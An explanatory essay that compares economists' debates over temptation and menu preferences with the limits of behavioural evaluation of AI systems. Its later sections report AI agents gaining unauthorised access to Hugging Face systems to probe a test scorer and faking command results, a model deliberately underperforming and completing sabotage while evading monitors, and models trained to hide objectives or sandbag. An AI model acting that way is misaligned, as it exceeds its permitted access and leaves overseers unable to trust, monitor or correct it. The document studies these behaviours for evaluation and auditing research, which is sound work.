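Dietrich and List defend *mentalism*, the view that the preferences and beliefs in economic theories are real states of people's minds and not just summaries of what people do. They agree with Gul and Pesendorfer that economists shouldn't try to reduce decisions to events in the brain. For example, we explain why a cat comes into the kitchen by saying that it wants to eat and believes there is food there, and we would learn less from a list of its nerve impulses. In their view, Gul and Pesendorfer have a good argument for leaving brain events out of economics, but wrongly treat it as an argument for leaving out mental states too.

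They reject step 4 even if choices are the only evidence economists may use. Archaeologists dig up pots, but their theories are about how people lived. In the same way, a theory tested only on choices can be about the preferences that cause them. They also argue that scientists normally accept that the things their best theories describe, such as electrons, exist. The best theories of decision making include preferences and beliefs, so economists should accept that these exist too, unless they have particular reasons to doubt the theories.

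The equivalence result exposes a gap in this argument. If menu rankings were our only evidence, two theories would be equally good, and only one of them would include a struggle to resist temptation. We couldn't decide whether that struggle exists by accepting whatever the best theory posits, because the two would be tied. In both theories, the salad eater has a settled view of what she wants and something tempts her, so the argument might support belief in those, but not in her struggle.

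Dietrich and List answer the problem of ties with a different argument. They distinguish cases where there is a fact that our evidence doesn't settle from cases where there is no fact. Their example, taken from Sen, is a dinner guest who picks the medium apple when there are three sizes and the small one when the large apple is gone. He may be polite, or he may have strange tastes that depend on what else is in the bowl. His choices fit both explanations, but we wouldn't conclude that he has no reason for them. We would ask him, or see whether he is polite about other things. A mentalist can say the same about the salad eater and treat the equivalence result as proof that we need other evidence.

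The result supports that conclusion for an observer who has only menu rankings. But the other evidence can also be choices, such as the salad eater's lunches and her offer for the friend.

### Should the morning ranking decide what is good for her?

Every gain in the table above is measured by her morning standards. Dekel and colleagues read the ranking of one-item menus as the person's view of what is "normatively appropriate", but they say this reading isn't a formal part of their model. The mathematics would be the same if her morning self were a puritan who ignored how much she enjoys burgers.

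Whether this matters depends on the mechanism. If she always resists, she orders the salad at lunch anyway, so removing the burger overrules nobody. If she sometimes gives in, then on a quarter of her visits removing it denies her the dish she most wants at lunch. She gains 1 by her morning standards in both cases, but in the second the restaurant has to put those standards ahead of her choice at lunch.

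Noor objects that temptation may also affect choices between menus. Suppose the salad eater walks past a burger bar on her way to book a table, and this adds 2 to the appeal of any menu with a burger on it. She then values {salad, burger} at 5 and {salad} at 4, so she books the table where burgers are served, and an observer sees no wish for commitment. If the extra appeal is 5, she ranks {burger} above {salad}. The observer would then infer that she wants a burger on reflection and that removing it would harm her. Temptation could therefore be hardest to detect from menu choices in the people it affects most.

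In a 2011 model, Noor himself looks at choices whose consequences are far away, assuming that distance weakens temptation. We would ask her to book a table for next month. This is still choice data, so a behaviourist could use it. But distance might also distort her judgement, because it is easy to be strict about a lunch a month before she will be hungry for it.

An experiment by Casari, which Lipman and Pesendorfer describe, gives some idea of how firmly people stand by choices they make well in advance. Casari offered participants a choice between $100 and a later payment of $110, and 65% preferred the $110 when both payments were far off but the $100 when they were near. Of these people, 61.5% committed to the later payment when doing so was free, but only 17.9% did when it cost $2. Many of them apparently saw little value in protecting their advance choice. Noor has pointed out that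 such reversals needn't be lapses, since a person may have good reasons to weigh the same trade-off differently at different dates.

Gul and Pesendorfer's definition of welfare doesn't settle the matter when a person's choices conflict. The salad eater would choose {salad} in the morning and a burger on some days at lunch. We still have to decide which choice defines her welfare, and observing more of her choices won't decide it for us. The slides use the definition against Gruber and Kőszegi, who argued that when people's choices at different times conflict, we can no longer assume that they act in their own best interests, so a benevolent planner would want to step in. But such a conflict doesn't tell the planner what is good for people either. Dekel and Lipman can't imagine how anyone could *prove* what is best for a person, and hope only for an assumption that deserves more confidence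 than the rule that whatever she chooses is best for her.

There is also a case where more choices wouldn't even identify the mechanism. In Bénabou and Pycia's model, a planner and a doer inside the diner struggle over every lunch, but she ignores the strain when she decides in the morning. Another diner could make all the same choices, at every stage, without any struggle. Neither would pay for the pill against strain, because the first ignores the strain and the second feels none.

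A behaviourist would treat these two women as the same, and so can an economist who only has to predict what they buy. But *How mindless is standard economics really?* argues that standard economics already has content that no general choice procedure can reveal, and that economists make meaningful use of other evidence. If it matters how a person's lunches feel to her, the pill would help one of these women, and we could find out which one only by asking them.

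## Do behavioural evaluations of AI systems face the same limit?

Developers mostly check an AI system by giving it inputs and recording what it does, as an observer would check a diner. Such a test is called a *behavioural evaluation*. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes these tests as the dominant way to assess whether *language models*, programs trained on large amounts of text to produce more of it, follow their developers' intended aims.

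A clean set of results can fail to identify the mechanism for three reasons. The first is *equivalence*, where two mechanisms may agree on every possible observation of one kind, as the two accounts of the salad eater agree on every ranking of menus. The second is *poor coverage*, where the tests may include too few situations, so that two mechanisms look alike only because nobody has tried the inputs on which they differ. The third is *reaction to testing*, where the system may behave differently because someone is testing it. More varied tests can fix poor coverage but not equivalence, and they help with reaction to testing only if they stop looking like tests.

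### Inferring a reward from behaviour

Equivalence is a familiar problem in *inverse reinforcement learning*. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program learns to collect as much reward as it can, and a *reward function* gives the reward for each step. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer the reward function from behaviour. Ng and Russell, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), characterised all the reward functions under which a given way of behaving is best. There are always many, including a reward of zero for every step, which fits anything an agent does because it makes every way of behaving equally good.

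Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out how much various kinds of data leave open. Suppose an office robot can go straight from the hall to a desk, or fetch coffee from the kitchen on the way. A reward that comes one step later counts for half as much. Here are two reward functions for it, with invented numbers:

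| Step | Rewards the delivery | Mostly rewards the kitchen visit |
|---|---|---|
| Hall to desk, no coffee | 1 | 1 |
| Hall to kitchen | 0 | 3 |
| Kitchen to desk, with coffee | 8 | 2 |
| Total for the kitchen route | 0 + ½ × 8 = 4 | 3 + ½ × 2 = 4 |

The robot fetches coffee either way, because 4 is more than 1. We can turn one function into the other by *potential shaping*. We give each place a number, here 6 for the kitchen and 0 for the others. We then change the reward for each step by adding half the number of the place the robot enters and subtracting the number of the place it leaves. Entering the kitchen then earns an extra 3. Leaving it one step later loses 6, which is discounted by half to 3, so the two changes cancel.

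A robot that never makes mistakes reveals even less than this, because it would behave the same way if the kitchen route were worth 400. A robot that sometimes makes mistakes can reveal more. Suppose the odds of its choosing the better route grow exponentially with the difference in value, at a rate the observer knows. With a difference of 3 and a rate of one, the odds are about 20 to 1, so the observer can infer the difference from how often the robot errs. But the difference is 3 under both functions in the table, so the observer can't use the mistakes to tell the functions apart. A ranking of lotteries over whole routes wouldn't distinguish them either.

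A different kind of data, comparisons between fragments of behaviour, does separate them. Someone who knows the reward function could compare the single step from hall to kitchen with doing nothing. They would be indifferent if only the delivery counts, and prefer the step if the kitchen visit counts. Skalse and colleagues prove that unlimited noisy comparisons between such fragments determine the reward for every possible step, if the noise has the exponential form just described. They also prove that if neither of two kinds of data contains all the information in the other, combining them leaves less ambiguity than either alone. The salad eater's lunches and her menu ranking complement each other in a similar way.

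The ambiguity is harmless for planning the robot's route in this building, since either function will do, just as a restaurant can drop burgers without knowing how the salad eater copes with them. But it can become harmful when conditions change. Suppose a shortcut across an icy yard is equally likely to end in a safe crossing or a fall. One function gives 4 for a safe crossing and 0 for a fall, and another gives the reverse, so the shortcut is worth 2 under both. If the ice gets worse and the robot falls 90% of the time, the shortcut is worth 0.4 under the first function and 3.6 under the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that when rewards can depend on how a step turns out, changing the odds can leave the value of the affected actions completely undetermined.

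### When the observer doesn't know how the agent plans

These results assume that the observer knows how the agent turns rewards into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop this assumption. They wrote about inferring what people want, but the argument works for any agent. They divide an agent into a reward function and a *planner*, which is whatever turns the reward function into behaviour, mistakes included. Three very different combinations fit a program that always orders salad when it could have a burger:

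| Planner | Reward for salad | Reward for burger | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the highest reward | 1 | 0 | Salad |
| Picks the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | Salad |
| Follows a fixed routine | 0 | 0 | Salad |

We can explain any behaviour, however complicated, in two opposite ways. If we assign a reward of 1 to whatever the agent does in each situation and 0 to everything else, the agent looks perfectly rational. If we reverse those rewards and assume that it seeks the lowest, it looks perfectly perverse. Armstrong and Mindermann suppose that the observer knows what the agent would do in every situation, so no further observation could help. The equivalence is more complete here than in the salad eater's case, because her two accounts at least make different predictions about lunch.

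The difference matters when someone acts on the inferred reward. A helper trying to give the program what it values would serve it salad if it seeks reward and a burger if it avoids reward.

One might hope to choose the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both planner and reward, and argue that this makes things worse. All three combinations in the table need little more than a description of the behaviour itself, whereas a realistic account of a person's aims and biases would probably be longer. Reversing both the planner and the reward of the realistic account adds almost nothing to its length, so simplicity can't even exclude the opposite of the truth. (The argument needs a reasonable programming language, because someone could design one in which the realistic account is very short.)

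Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer has to add assumptions about what counts as a sensible aim or planner. Menu theorists make such an assumption when they treat a woman who picks {salad} over {burger} in the morning as wanting the salad. Someone with the opposite preferences who always picked the menu she liked least would make the same choices. Nobody takes that possibility seriously, and Armstrong and Mindermann point out that we often agree about who is being irrational, which suggests that we share the necessary assumptions. It is less clear that those assumptions suit AI systems, which needn't fail in the ways people do.

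### Passing a finite set of tests

Santos-Grueiro asks what an evaluator can conclude about a system that has passed its tests. His definitions are:

- An *evaluation regime* is a test procedure that shows the evaluator a finite set of *histories*, or sequences of inputs and responses.
- A *hypothesis* about the system specifies how it would respond to any history, tested or not.
- A system has *evaluation awareness* if its responses depend on some signal that is correlated with the tests. It doesn't have to understand the signal. Reliance on the typical format of test questions is enough.
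- A hypothesis is *verifiable* if no other hypothesis gives the same probabilities to all possible test results.

The theorem assumes that the evaluator sees only finitely many histories, that the hypotheses under consideration include some in which behaviour depends on the signal, and that at least two hypotheses agree on every tested history but differ on some untested ones. No test within that regime can then tell those hypotheses apart, so good behaviour in the tests identifies only a class of possible systems, some of which may behave badly elsewhere.

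The proof is short because the assumption that two hypotheses agree wherever the evaluator looks already contains most of the conclusion. It would work equally well for a system with no evaluation awareness. Santos-Grueiro acknowledges that such pairs of hypotheses exist simply because testing is finite, so the theorem is mainly about poor coverage. Wider tests could in principle separate the hypotheses, because they disagree about the same kind of behaviour that the evaluator already observes. The problem Dekel and Lipman found is different, because it remains even when the observer has seen the ranking of every menu.

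Evaluation awareness makes wider testing harder. Suppose a system behaves well whenever a certain signal is present. If every new test contains the signal, adding questions will never reveal the bad behaviour. To see it, the evaluator has to remove the signal or watch the system in ordinary use.

Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with agents that cross a grid containing deadly lava. The bridge has blue guardrails in all 1,000 test layouts, but only half the time in actual use. Three different agents can pass every test. The first always avoids the lava. The second navigates by the guardrails and fails without them. The third aims to save steps, treats plentiful guardrails as a sign of a test, and takes a risky shortcut when they are scarce.

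Ten layouts drawn at random from actual use would be more useful than these 1,000 tests. The chance that all ten would have guardrails is only 1 in 1,024, so the evaluator would almost certainly see how each agent copes without them. Random sampling is much less effective at finding rare failures. If an agent fails on one layout in a million, a random sample of 1,000 layouts has about a 0.1% chance of including a failure.

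Santos-Grueiro also derives a limit on how much a system's behaviour can differ between tests and use, given how well it can detect which one it is in. Suppose the only difference it can detect is a phrase that appears in 60% of tests and 40% of real requests. By his formula, no response can then be more than about 20 percentage points more common in tests than in use. The limit is much looser when the system can combine many clues. If it detects fifty independent clues of the same strength, it can tell whether it is being tested more than nine times in ten by following what most of them indicate, and its behaviour could then differ by over 80 points.

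The limit also shows that a system may recognise every test and still behave identically in use. Measuring how well it recognises tests therefore gives only an upper bound on how much its behaviour could change. To find the actual change, an evaluator has to compare its responses to the same requests with and without clues that it is being tested. Santos-Grueiro cites studies in which models adapted to assessments, including by *sandbagging*, or performing below their ability. He also shows that an ordinary small language model can behave well when there are explicit signs of a test and differently when there are none.

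We can compare the four cases by asking what further evidence would help:

| What the observer has | What remains open | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| A person's ranking of every menu | Whether she resists at a cost or sometimes gives in | Her later choices, if she foresees them correctly |
| The robot's behaviour in one building | Whether the reward is for the coffee or the kitchen visit | Comparisons between single steps |
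| Everything an agent would ever do | Whether it seeks reward, avoids it or has none | Assumptions about its planner, or evidence from inside it |
| Good behaviour on a finite set of tests | Whether it behaves well elsewhere | More varied tests with no signs of testing |

### What is random in a language model's choices?

A language model may answer the same question differently each time, which makes it natural to describe its choices with a random utility model. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, did this for 23 models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot, and repeatedly asked each model which of two it would prefer. They then gave each outcome x a utility drawn from a normal distribution with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x), independently of the others. The predicted probability of choosing x over y is

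P(x over y) = Φ[(μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))],

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. If the means are 1 and 0 and both variances are ½, for example, the model should choose x 84% of the time.

This formula fitted larger models better than smaller ones. The largest models' preferences were circular in fewer than 1% of sampled triples. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that language models have coherent values, some of them disturbing. They calculate that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life.

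We can't tell from the fit what the randomness consists of. Part of it comes from a setting the operator chooses, called the *temperature* (τ). Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, explain that a model gives each possible next piece of text a score and draws one at random. The odds between two answers with scores a and b are e^((a − b)/τ) to 1. This is a standard random utility model in which the scores are the utilities and τ determines the amount of noise.

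Suppose a model's scores for "salad" and "burger" give odds of 3 to 1 at a temperature of 1, so it orders salad 75% of the time. If the operator halves the temperature, the odds become 9 to 1 and the model orders salad 90% of the time, even though the relative appeal of the two dishes hasn't changed.

For a single question, we can write any positive probabilities in random utility form, so a language model's fit to that form is no evidence that it has a preference. We need to test whether the scores stay stable when the question changes in ways that shouldn't matter. Buchanan and Foster did this by asking models to choose between investments. The models almost always preferred a higher return with lower risk, and their rankings were consistent. But listing an investment in a different position could change its score, and adding a third investment that was worse than both others could change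 how strongly a model preferred one of those two. The order of preference was fairly stable but its strength was not, so it is risky to read the frequency of an answer as the strength of a desire.

Mazeika and colleagues also found that the order of the options can affect the choice. When they asked GPT-4o to choose between $3,000 and a car, it picked whichever came first. But it chose $10,000 over the car, and the car over $1,000, in either order. They interpret always picking the first option as a sign of indifference, and average the two orders to get a 50% preference. Averaging also made their utilities better at predicting other choices.

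That supports averaging, but not necessarily the researchers' interpretation. A constant bias towards the first option would also decide only the choices between options the model ranks closely, and averaging would remove it too. On either interpretation, the 50% comes from the researchers swapping the order of the options, not from a preference that changes between the car and the money from one occasion to the next. The model gave the same answer every time to each version of the question.

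Changes of wording seem to matter less, at least for the two models that Mazeika and colleagues checked most closely for this. The rankings of GPT-4o and its smaller version hardly changed across seven languages, different phrasings and different option labels, or when the questions followed long stretches of unrelated software code. But *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) reports that a model's ranking of countries shifts with the context in which it is deployed. A model may ignore irrelevant text and still respond to clues about what job it is doing, so a ranking's stability when irrelevant text changes is weak evidence that it will stay stable when the job changes.

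### One ranking or several?

Some researchers assume that the remaining variation is noise. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026), for example, fits a single set of utilities to a model's choices, on the assumption that its answers differ because of sampling, not because its tastes vary. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) tests this assumption by asking seven open-weight models to compare cities by population, isotopes by half-life and jokes by how funny they are, and to choose which people a runaway car should hit.

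If each option has one fixed score plus independent noise of the same kind, and A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A should beat C at least as often as it beats B and at least as often as B beats C. The models broke this rule too often for chance to explain, even when Chawla and colleagues held the wording and the order of options fixed. One model chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

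A mixture of consistent rankings can produce such a cycle. Suppose a model draws one of three rankings with equal probability, A > B > C, B > C > A, or C > A > B. It then prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, each two-thirds of the time. Chawla and colleagues found that mixtures of rankings often predicted unseen choices better than a single ranking did.

They present this as evidence against random utility models, but they use the term only for models that add independent noise to a fixed score. A mixture of rankings is also a random utility model in Gul and Pesendorfer's sense, since a ranking is drawn at random and the best option under it is chosen. A stronger cycle would count against every model of this kind. Any one ranking can agree with at most two of the statements "A beats B", "B beats C" and "C beats A", so their probabilities can't add up to more than 2. If an AI system chose A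 over B, B over C and C over A 80% of the time each, the total would be 2.4, which no mixture of rankings could produce.

Breaking the rule doesn't refute the formula that Mazeika and colleagues used either, because they let the noise differ between outcomes. Suppose x, y and z have means of 2, 1 and 0, and variances of 0.1, 0.1 and 10. The formula then predicts that x beats y 99% of the time but beats z only 74% of the time, which breaks the rule without any cycle. But the formula can't produce the athlete's cycle, because it always gives the outcome with the higher mean more than a 50% chance of beating the other.

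These results are compatible with others that look much tidier. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted one ranking to each of seven recent models in each of four subject areas, and predicted 94% of the choices held back from the fitting. Predicting which of two options a model will pick is easier than predicting how often it will pick it, and the remaining 6% could still reflect several rankings. The models and questions also differ. For the runaway car, Chawla and colleagues needed only one ranking for Gemma 4 31B, but almost five for DeepSeek-R1 14B.

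The rankings do not necessarily represent values, because some models' choices took several rankings to describe even when the question was about city populations, where taste has no role. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third among 50 American cities in some of its rankings and 41st in the most common one. The same formula can therefore describe conflicting values or conflicting beliefs, much as a preference for a longer menu can reflect either uncertain tastes or an expectation of new information. Chawla and colleagues claim only that models choose *as if* they had several rankings, and they acknowledge that noise affecting several options together could produce the same pattern of choices.

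Another worry is that most of these choices have no consequences. Mazeika and colleagues asked models which outcome they would prefer, but the chosen outcomes were never carried out. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) inferred preferences from models' choices between actions with uncertain results, and found that the inferred preferences described the models' later behaviour much better than their stated preferences did.

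### Could an AI system take part in a menu experiment?

There appears to be no published study in which a language model chooses between menus or can remove one of its own later options. Buchanan and Foster call their sets of investments "menus", but the models only choose *from* them.

The nearest work concerns waiting. Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026), in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, ran agents based on eight families of language models 84,540 times and recorded when, if ever, each one claimed a reward instead of continuing to wait. These records could show that an agent gave in, but not whether it would have removed the option to claim. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models, as people often do, discount money steeply over short delays and more gently over long ones. This pattern can lead people to change their minds and to want to commit in advance,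 but the researchers didn't ask the models whether they would commit.

An experimenter could run much more thorough tests on an AI system than on people. Toussaert had only 27 people to use in estimating how often those with the self-control ranking give in. If a language model took the tempting option in 370 of 10,000 reruns, we would know the rate to within about 0.4 percentage points. The experimenter could also assign every menu, which would remove the problem of diners who avoid certain restaurants. And a fresh copy remembers nothing from earlier runs, so its earlier choices can't change its ranking of menus.

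Dekel and Lipman's proof would apply to an AI system whose ranking of menus fits the self-control model, since the proof uses only the ranking. But the experimenter would first have to show that the system has a ranking of menus. It should give the same answer when the menus swap places, and adding a menu that nobody would want shouldn't affect its choice between the others. Buchanan and Foster's results suggest that the strength of the system's preferences, which the gap test needs, might fail such checks even if their order passed.

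The experimenter would also have to show that the system can predict its own choices. This is easier to check with an AI system than with Toussaert's participants, who might have changed their behaviour to match their forecasts. One copy of the system can make the forecast, and other copies that haven't seen it can make the choices. If the forecast reflects something particular to the system, it should be more accurate than a forecast by a different model with the same information.

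Temperature complicates this check. The model that orders salad 75% of the time at a temperature of 1 does so 90% of the time at 0.5. To value {salad, burger} correctly, it would have to account for its temperature, which the operator may never have mentioned. An observer who ignored temperature could mistake a change in it for overconfidence or an effort to resist temptation.

It is harder to get a choice between menus that temptation doesn't affect. The salad eater can book her table hours before lunch. But when a language model is asked to choose between menus, the question already describes the tempting option, and the same model later chooses from the menu. Noor's objection that temptation may affect choices between menus therefore seems more serious for language models than for people. The first question could describe the options less specifically, but the description might then be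 too vague for the model to rank the intended menus.

A model might also choose a restriction because its training text describes people who do. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025) reproduces an exchange in which a model chose between earlier and later rewards. Its stated reason, when asked, was that it had simulated "a plausible human-like decision pattern" from behavioural economics. That explanation may be no more reliable than the choice, but it suggests that a model trained on text about dieters could choose {salad} without being any more likely to order the burger.

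To guard against this, an experimenter could use unfamiliar options and attach a penalty to each restriction, such as less time for the task. They could also offer restrictions that remove the useful option and keep the tempting one, as the gym study did with contracts to exercise less. A model that accepted these as well as restrictions that remove the tempting option would probably be responding to the offer of a restriction, not to how it expected to behave later.

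## Can evidence from inside an AI system settle what its behaviour leaves open?

Santos-Grueiro's theorem concerns an evaluator who sees only a system's inputs and outputs. Developers can also read the reasoning that many language models write before acting, record the numbers a model computes to produce each word, and change those numbers while it runs. Economists who argued about brain scans had nothing comparable, because nobody can rerun the salad eater's lunch with one state of her brain changed and everything else the same.

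### Three kinds of added evidence

Suppose an AI agent ranks menus as the salad eater does, and we want to know why it would give something up to remove the burger.

An AI agent's *written reasoning*, or *chain of thought*, might contain a forecast. The agent may write that it would probably order the burger if it could, or that it would order the salad but find the burger distracting. Such a forecast resembles the beliefs Toussaert collected from her participants, except that nobody has to ask a question that might influence the answer.

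A model's *activations* are the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. Researchers often study them with a *probe*, a simple formula trained to detect some property from the activations. A probe for the burger's appeal could show whether that appeal was high or low when the agent ordered salad. If it was high, the agent passed up something that tempted it. But a probe finds only a correlation, and this one might just detect that the menu mentions a burger.

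In an *intervention*, researchers change an internal state and record what happens to the behaviour. This can show that the state affects the behaviour, which reading the reasoning or probing the activations cannot do.

### Weakening the temptation

Suppose researchers have found the state that encodes the burger's appeal and can halve that appeal, from 1 to ½. An agent that always resists will still order the salad, but resisting will lower its utility by only ½. An agent that never resists gives in with a probability proportional to the burger's appeal, so it will order half as many burgers.

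| Account of the agent | Salads before | Salads after | Value of {salad, burger} before | Value after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always resists | 100% | 100% | 3 | 3.5 |
| Never resists | 75% | 87.5% | 3 | 3.5 |

The menu's value rises by the same amount in both accounts, so researchers can distinguish them only by the orders. The value is still worth measuring as a check on the intervention, because if neither the value nor the orders changed, the researchers would probably have altered the wrong state.

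The orders already differed before anyone intervened, but they can't distinguish an agent that resists at a cost from a pessimist that always orders salad but wrongly expects to order the burger a quarter of the time. Halving the temptation doesn't separate these two either. Researchers could tell them apart by suppressing the expectation of giving in, because the pessimist would then value {salad, burger} at 4, while the agent that resists would still value it at 3.

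Interventions might also help with Noor's objection that temptation can affect choices between menus. Researchers could switch off the internal state that makes the burger tempting while the agent ranks menus, and restore it when the agent orders. But the agent may also use that state to predict that the burger will tempt it. It might then rank {salad, burger} as highly as {salad} only because it can't predict the temptation while the state is off.

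### A motive inferred from reasoning and messages

Investigators have had to infer a motive from much messier evidence. During a test of cybersecurity skills in July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents gained unauthorised access to systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, judged that the agents acted mainly to understand the test's automatic scorer, not to steal answers.

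Their actions alone did not settle this, because an agent with either aim would look for records of earlier attempts at the test, which might contain both answers and clues about the scoring.

METR had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' unedited reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent each other. These revealed a mistaken belief about how the test was scored. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve in the intended way, and within hours they had worked out how to generate the code that counted as a correct answer. But they had read the paper describing the test and concluded that the scorer would check *how* they got the code, and fail them for getting it the wrong way. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so they could have passed by handing in the code.

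This belief is the most persuasive evidence for METR's judgement. An agent that already has the answer gains little by stealing it, but if it expects the scorer to reject that answer, it has good reason to study the scorer. An observer who knew the real scoring rule and saw only the agents' actions would have struggled to explain why they kept going. The agents' division of labour is also consistent with METR's judgement. METR believes that most of the activity on the agents' message board between the evening of July 9 and the start of the attack on July 11 consisted of attempts to fool the scoring process.

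METR also tried to count motives, with less decisive results. Based on the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, an AI system tagged 97 as wanting access to the scorer or information about it, and 89 as wanting solutions or records of other attempts. At least 86 received both tags, so the tags barely distinguish the two motives. When the system picked one main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. METR adds that the two motives were often hard to tell apart, and that many agents had no clear idea how joining would help them.

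The agents tried to mislead the scorer, so we have to ask whether we can trust what they wrote. About 7% of the transcripts contain commands or results that agents had faked, always in small trials as far as METR could tell. But the agents showed no interest in disguising their reasoning, apparently because they thought the scorer wouldn't read it. One wrote, "Our thoughts aren't necessarily logged?" Like Toussaert's double-blind design, their mistaken belief that their reasoning was private may have reduced the incentive to pretend.

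The larger problem is that METR left most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, because many transcripts ran to millions of *tokens*, the word fragments that language models process. About 5% of the agents in the incident were copies of the same model. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and METR didn't have time to check the motive tags carefully.

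METR also couldn't run experiments on the research model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had withdrawn it after the incident. One obvious experiment would be to tell fresh copies that the scorer checks only the code. Handing in the code and no longer investigating the scorer would strongly support METR's account. Without such an experiment, the judgement depends on the agreement between what the agents wrote to themselves, what they wrote to each other and what they worked on. That agreement is decent evidence about the group, but much weaker about any particular agent.

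### When the reasoning leaves things out

Written reasoning can affect what a model does, because the model reads its own text as it continues. But the text may not include everything that affects the action. Researchers can test whether a step mattered by deleting it and letting the model continue. If the model still orders the salad after the sentence about its diet is deleted, that sentence probably wasn't the reason. This test can't reveal a reason the model never wrote down.

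Such omissions may be getting more common. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published when it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, reported that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. The post *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's fuller documentation, which measures this by how much incriminating information the reasoning contains when the model misbehaves. Astra was less likely to include such information and better at controlling what it wrote. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without being caught, and it sometimes completed sabotage tasks without alerting OpenAI's internal monitors. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hid coded reasoning inside innocent-looking text, and inferred that the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

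Reassuring results are harder to interpret when a model can hide its reasoning under pressure, even though it doesn't necessarily do so at other times. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI presents this as evidence that Astra is better aligned, which may well be true. But if the flags depended partly on written reasoning, Astra could have received fewer partly because its reasoning revealed less. Counting only the flags that a monitor would raise from actions would help to separate the two explanations.

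OpenAI concludes that auditors need methods beyond reading the chain of thought. Some outside researchers worry more about later models. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes their reaction to Astra's use of looped Transformers, which repeat the same layers of computation so that a model can do more work before it writes anything. They mainly feared that other companies would copy the design and extend it until nobody could read a model's reasoning steps. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry standard for keeping reasoning readable.

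### Looking for a hidden objective

To test how well auditors detect what a model is hiding, researchers need models whose secrets they already know. In an *auditing game*, one team trains a model to have a secret and another team tries to find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 game in which Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in its scoring and to conceal that objective. Three of the four human teams found the objective.

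People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Researchers have therefore built AI auditors that can play repeatedly. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that an AI auditor with tools for chat, data analysis and inspecting the model's internals solved the same game in 13% of attempts. It tended to get stuck on its early guesses. Running many copies in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%.

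Sheshadri and colleagues built a much larger set of games. They gave each copy of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model, one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Some copies learned the behaviour from sample conversations and others from documents describing it. The researchers then trained each copy not to confess, using one of two methods, which made 56 models in all. In each game, an AI auditor questioned a model and submitted ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, and it succeeded if any guess was right. The auditor played each model 16 times with each set of tools.

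| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Another model writes varied openings for the target to continue as plain text | 58.0% |
| Another model sets up varied conversations in which the target writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Another model writes varied prompts and first words for the target's replies | 51.6% |
| Steering the target's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

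The three most successful tools use only the model's outputs. Tools that read or change activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models, which had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. With the stronger training against confession, these tools did slightly worse on average than chat alone.

The honesty result is a warning for the salad experiment. The researchers measured how activations differ between honest and dishonest responses, and added that difference to the model's activations as it replied. Models steered this way often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the auditor wasted time investigating them. The intervention changed behaviour, but not simply by making the model more truthful. Similarly, researchers might lower a state they have labelled "temptation" and find that they have changed the agent's interest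 in food generally.

Even when internal evidence helped in these games, it usually did so by suggesting what to ask. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when a conversation turned to specific laws. With chat alone, the auditor found this in one of 16 attempts. A tool that breaks activations into recognisable topics raised that to eight, because topics such as AI governance prompted the auditor to ask about policy until the bias appeared. The right questions would have exposed the bias without internal evidence, and with two of the tools that use only outputs, the auditor succeeded in 15 of 16 attempts. The result shows that internal evidence can help an auditor find behaviour its questions had missed, but not that it can distinguish two mechanisms that behave identically.

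A game about sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, comes closer to that harder problem. A model that is hiding an ability may give the same wrong answers as one that lacks it. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, one team trained five models, some of which underperformed under certain conditions, and another team tried to identify them. Methods based only on outputs failed because the sandbagging models imitated a weaker model too well. Probes of the activations looked more promising, although simple versions were vulnerable to other trained behaviours. According to the researchers' summary, *Auditing games for sandbagging*, the auditors classified only one of the five models correctly using output-based methods and probes for deception. They got two right once they could also train the models further. This intervention can help tell the models apart because one that is hiding an ability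 should usually recover it faster than another can learn it from scratch.

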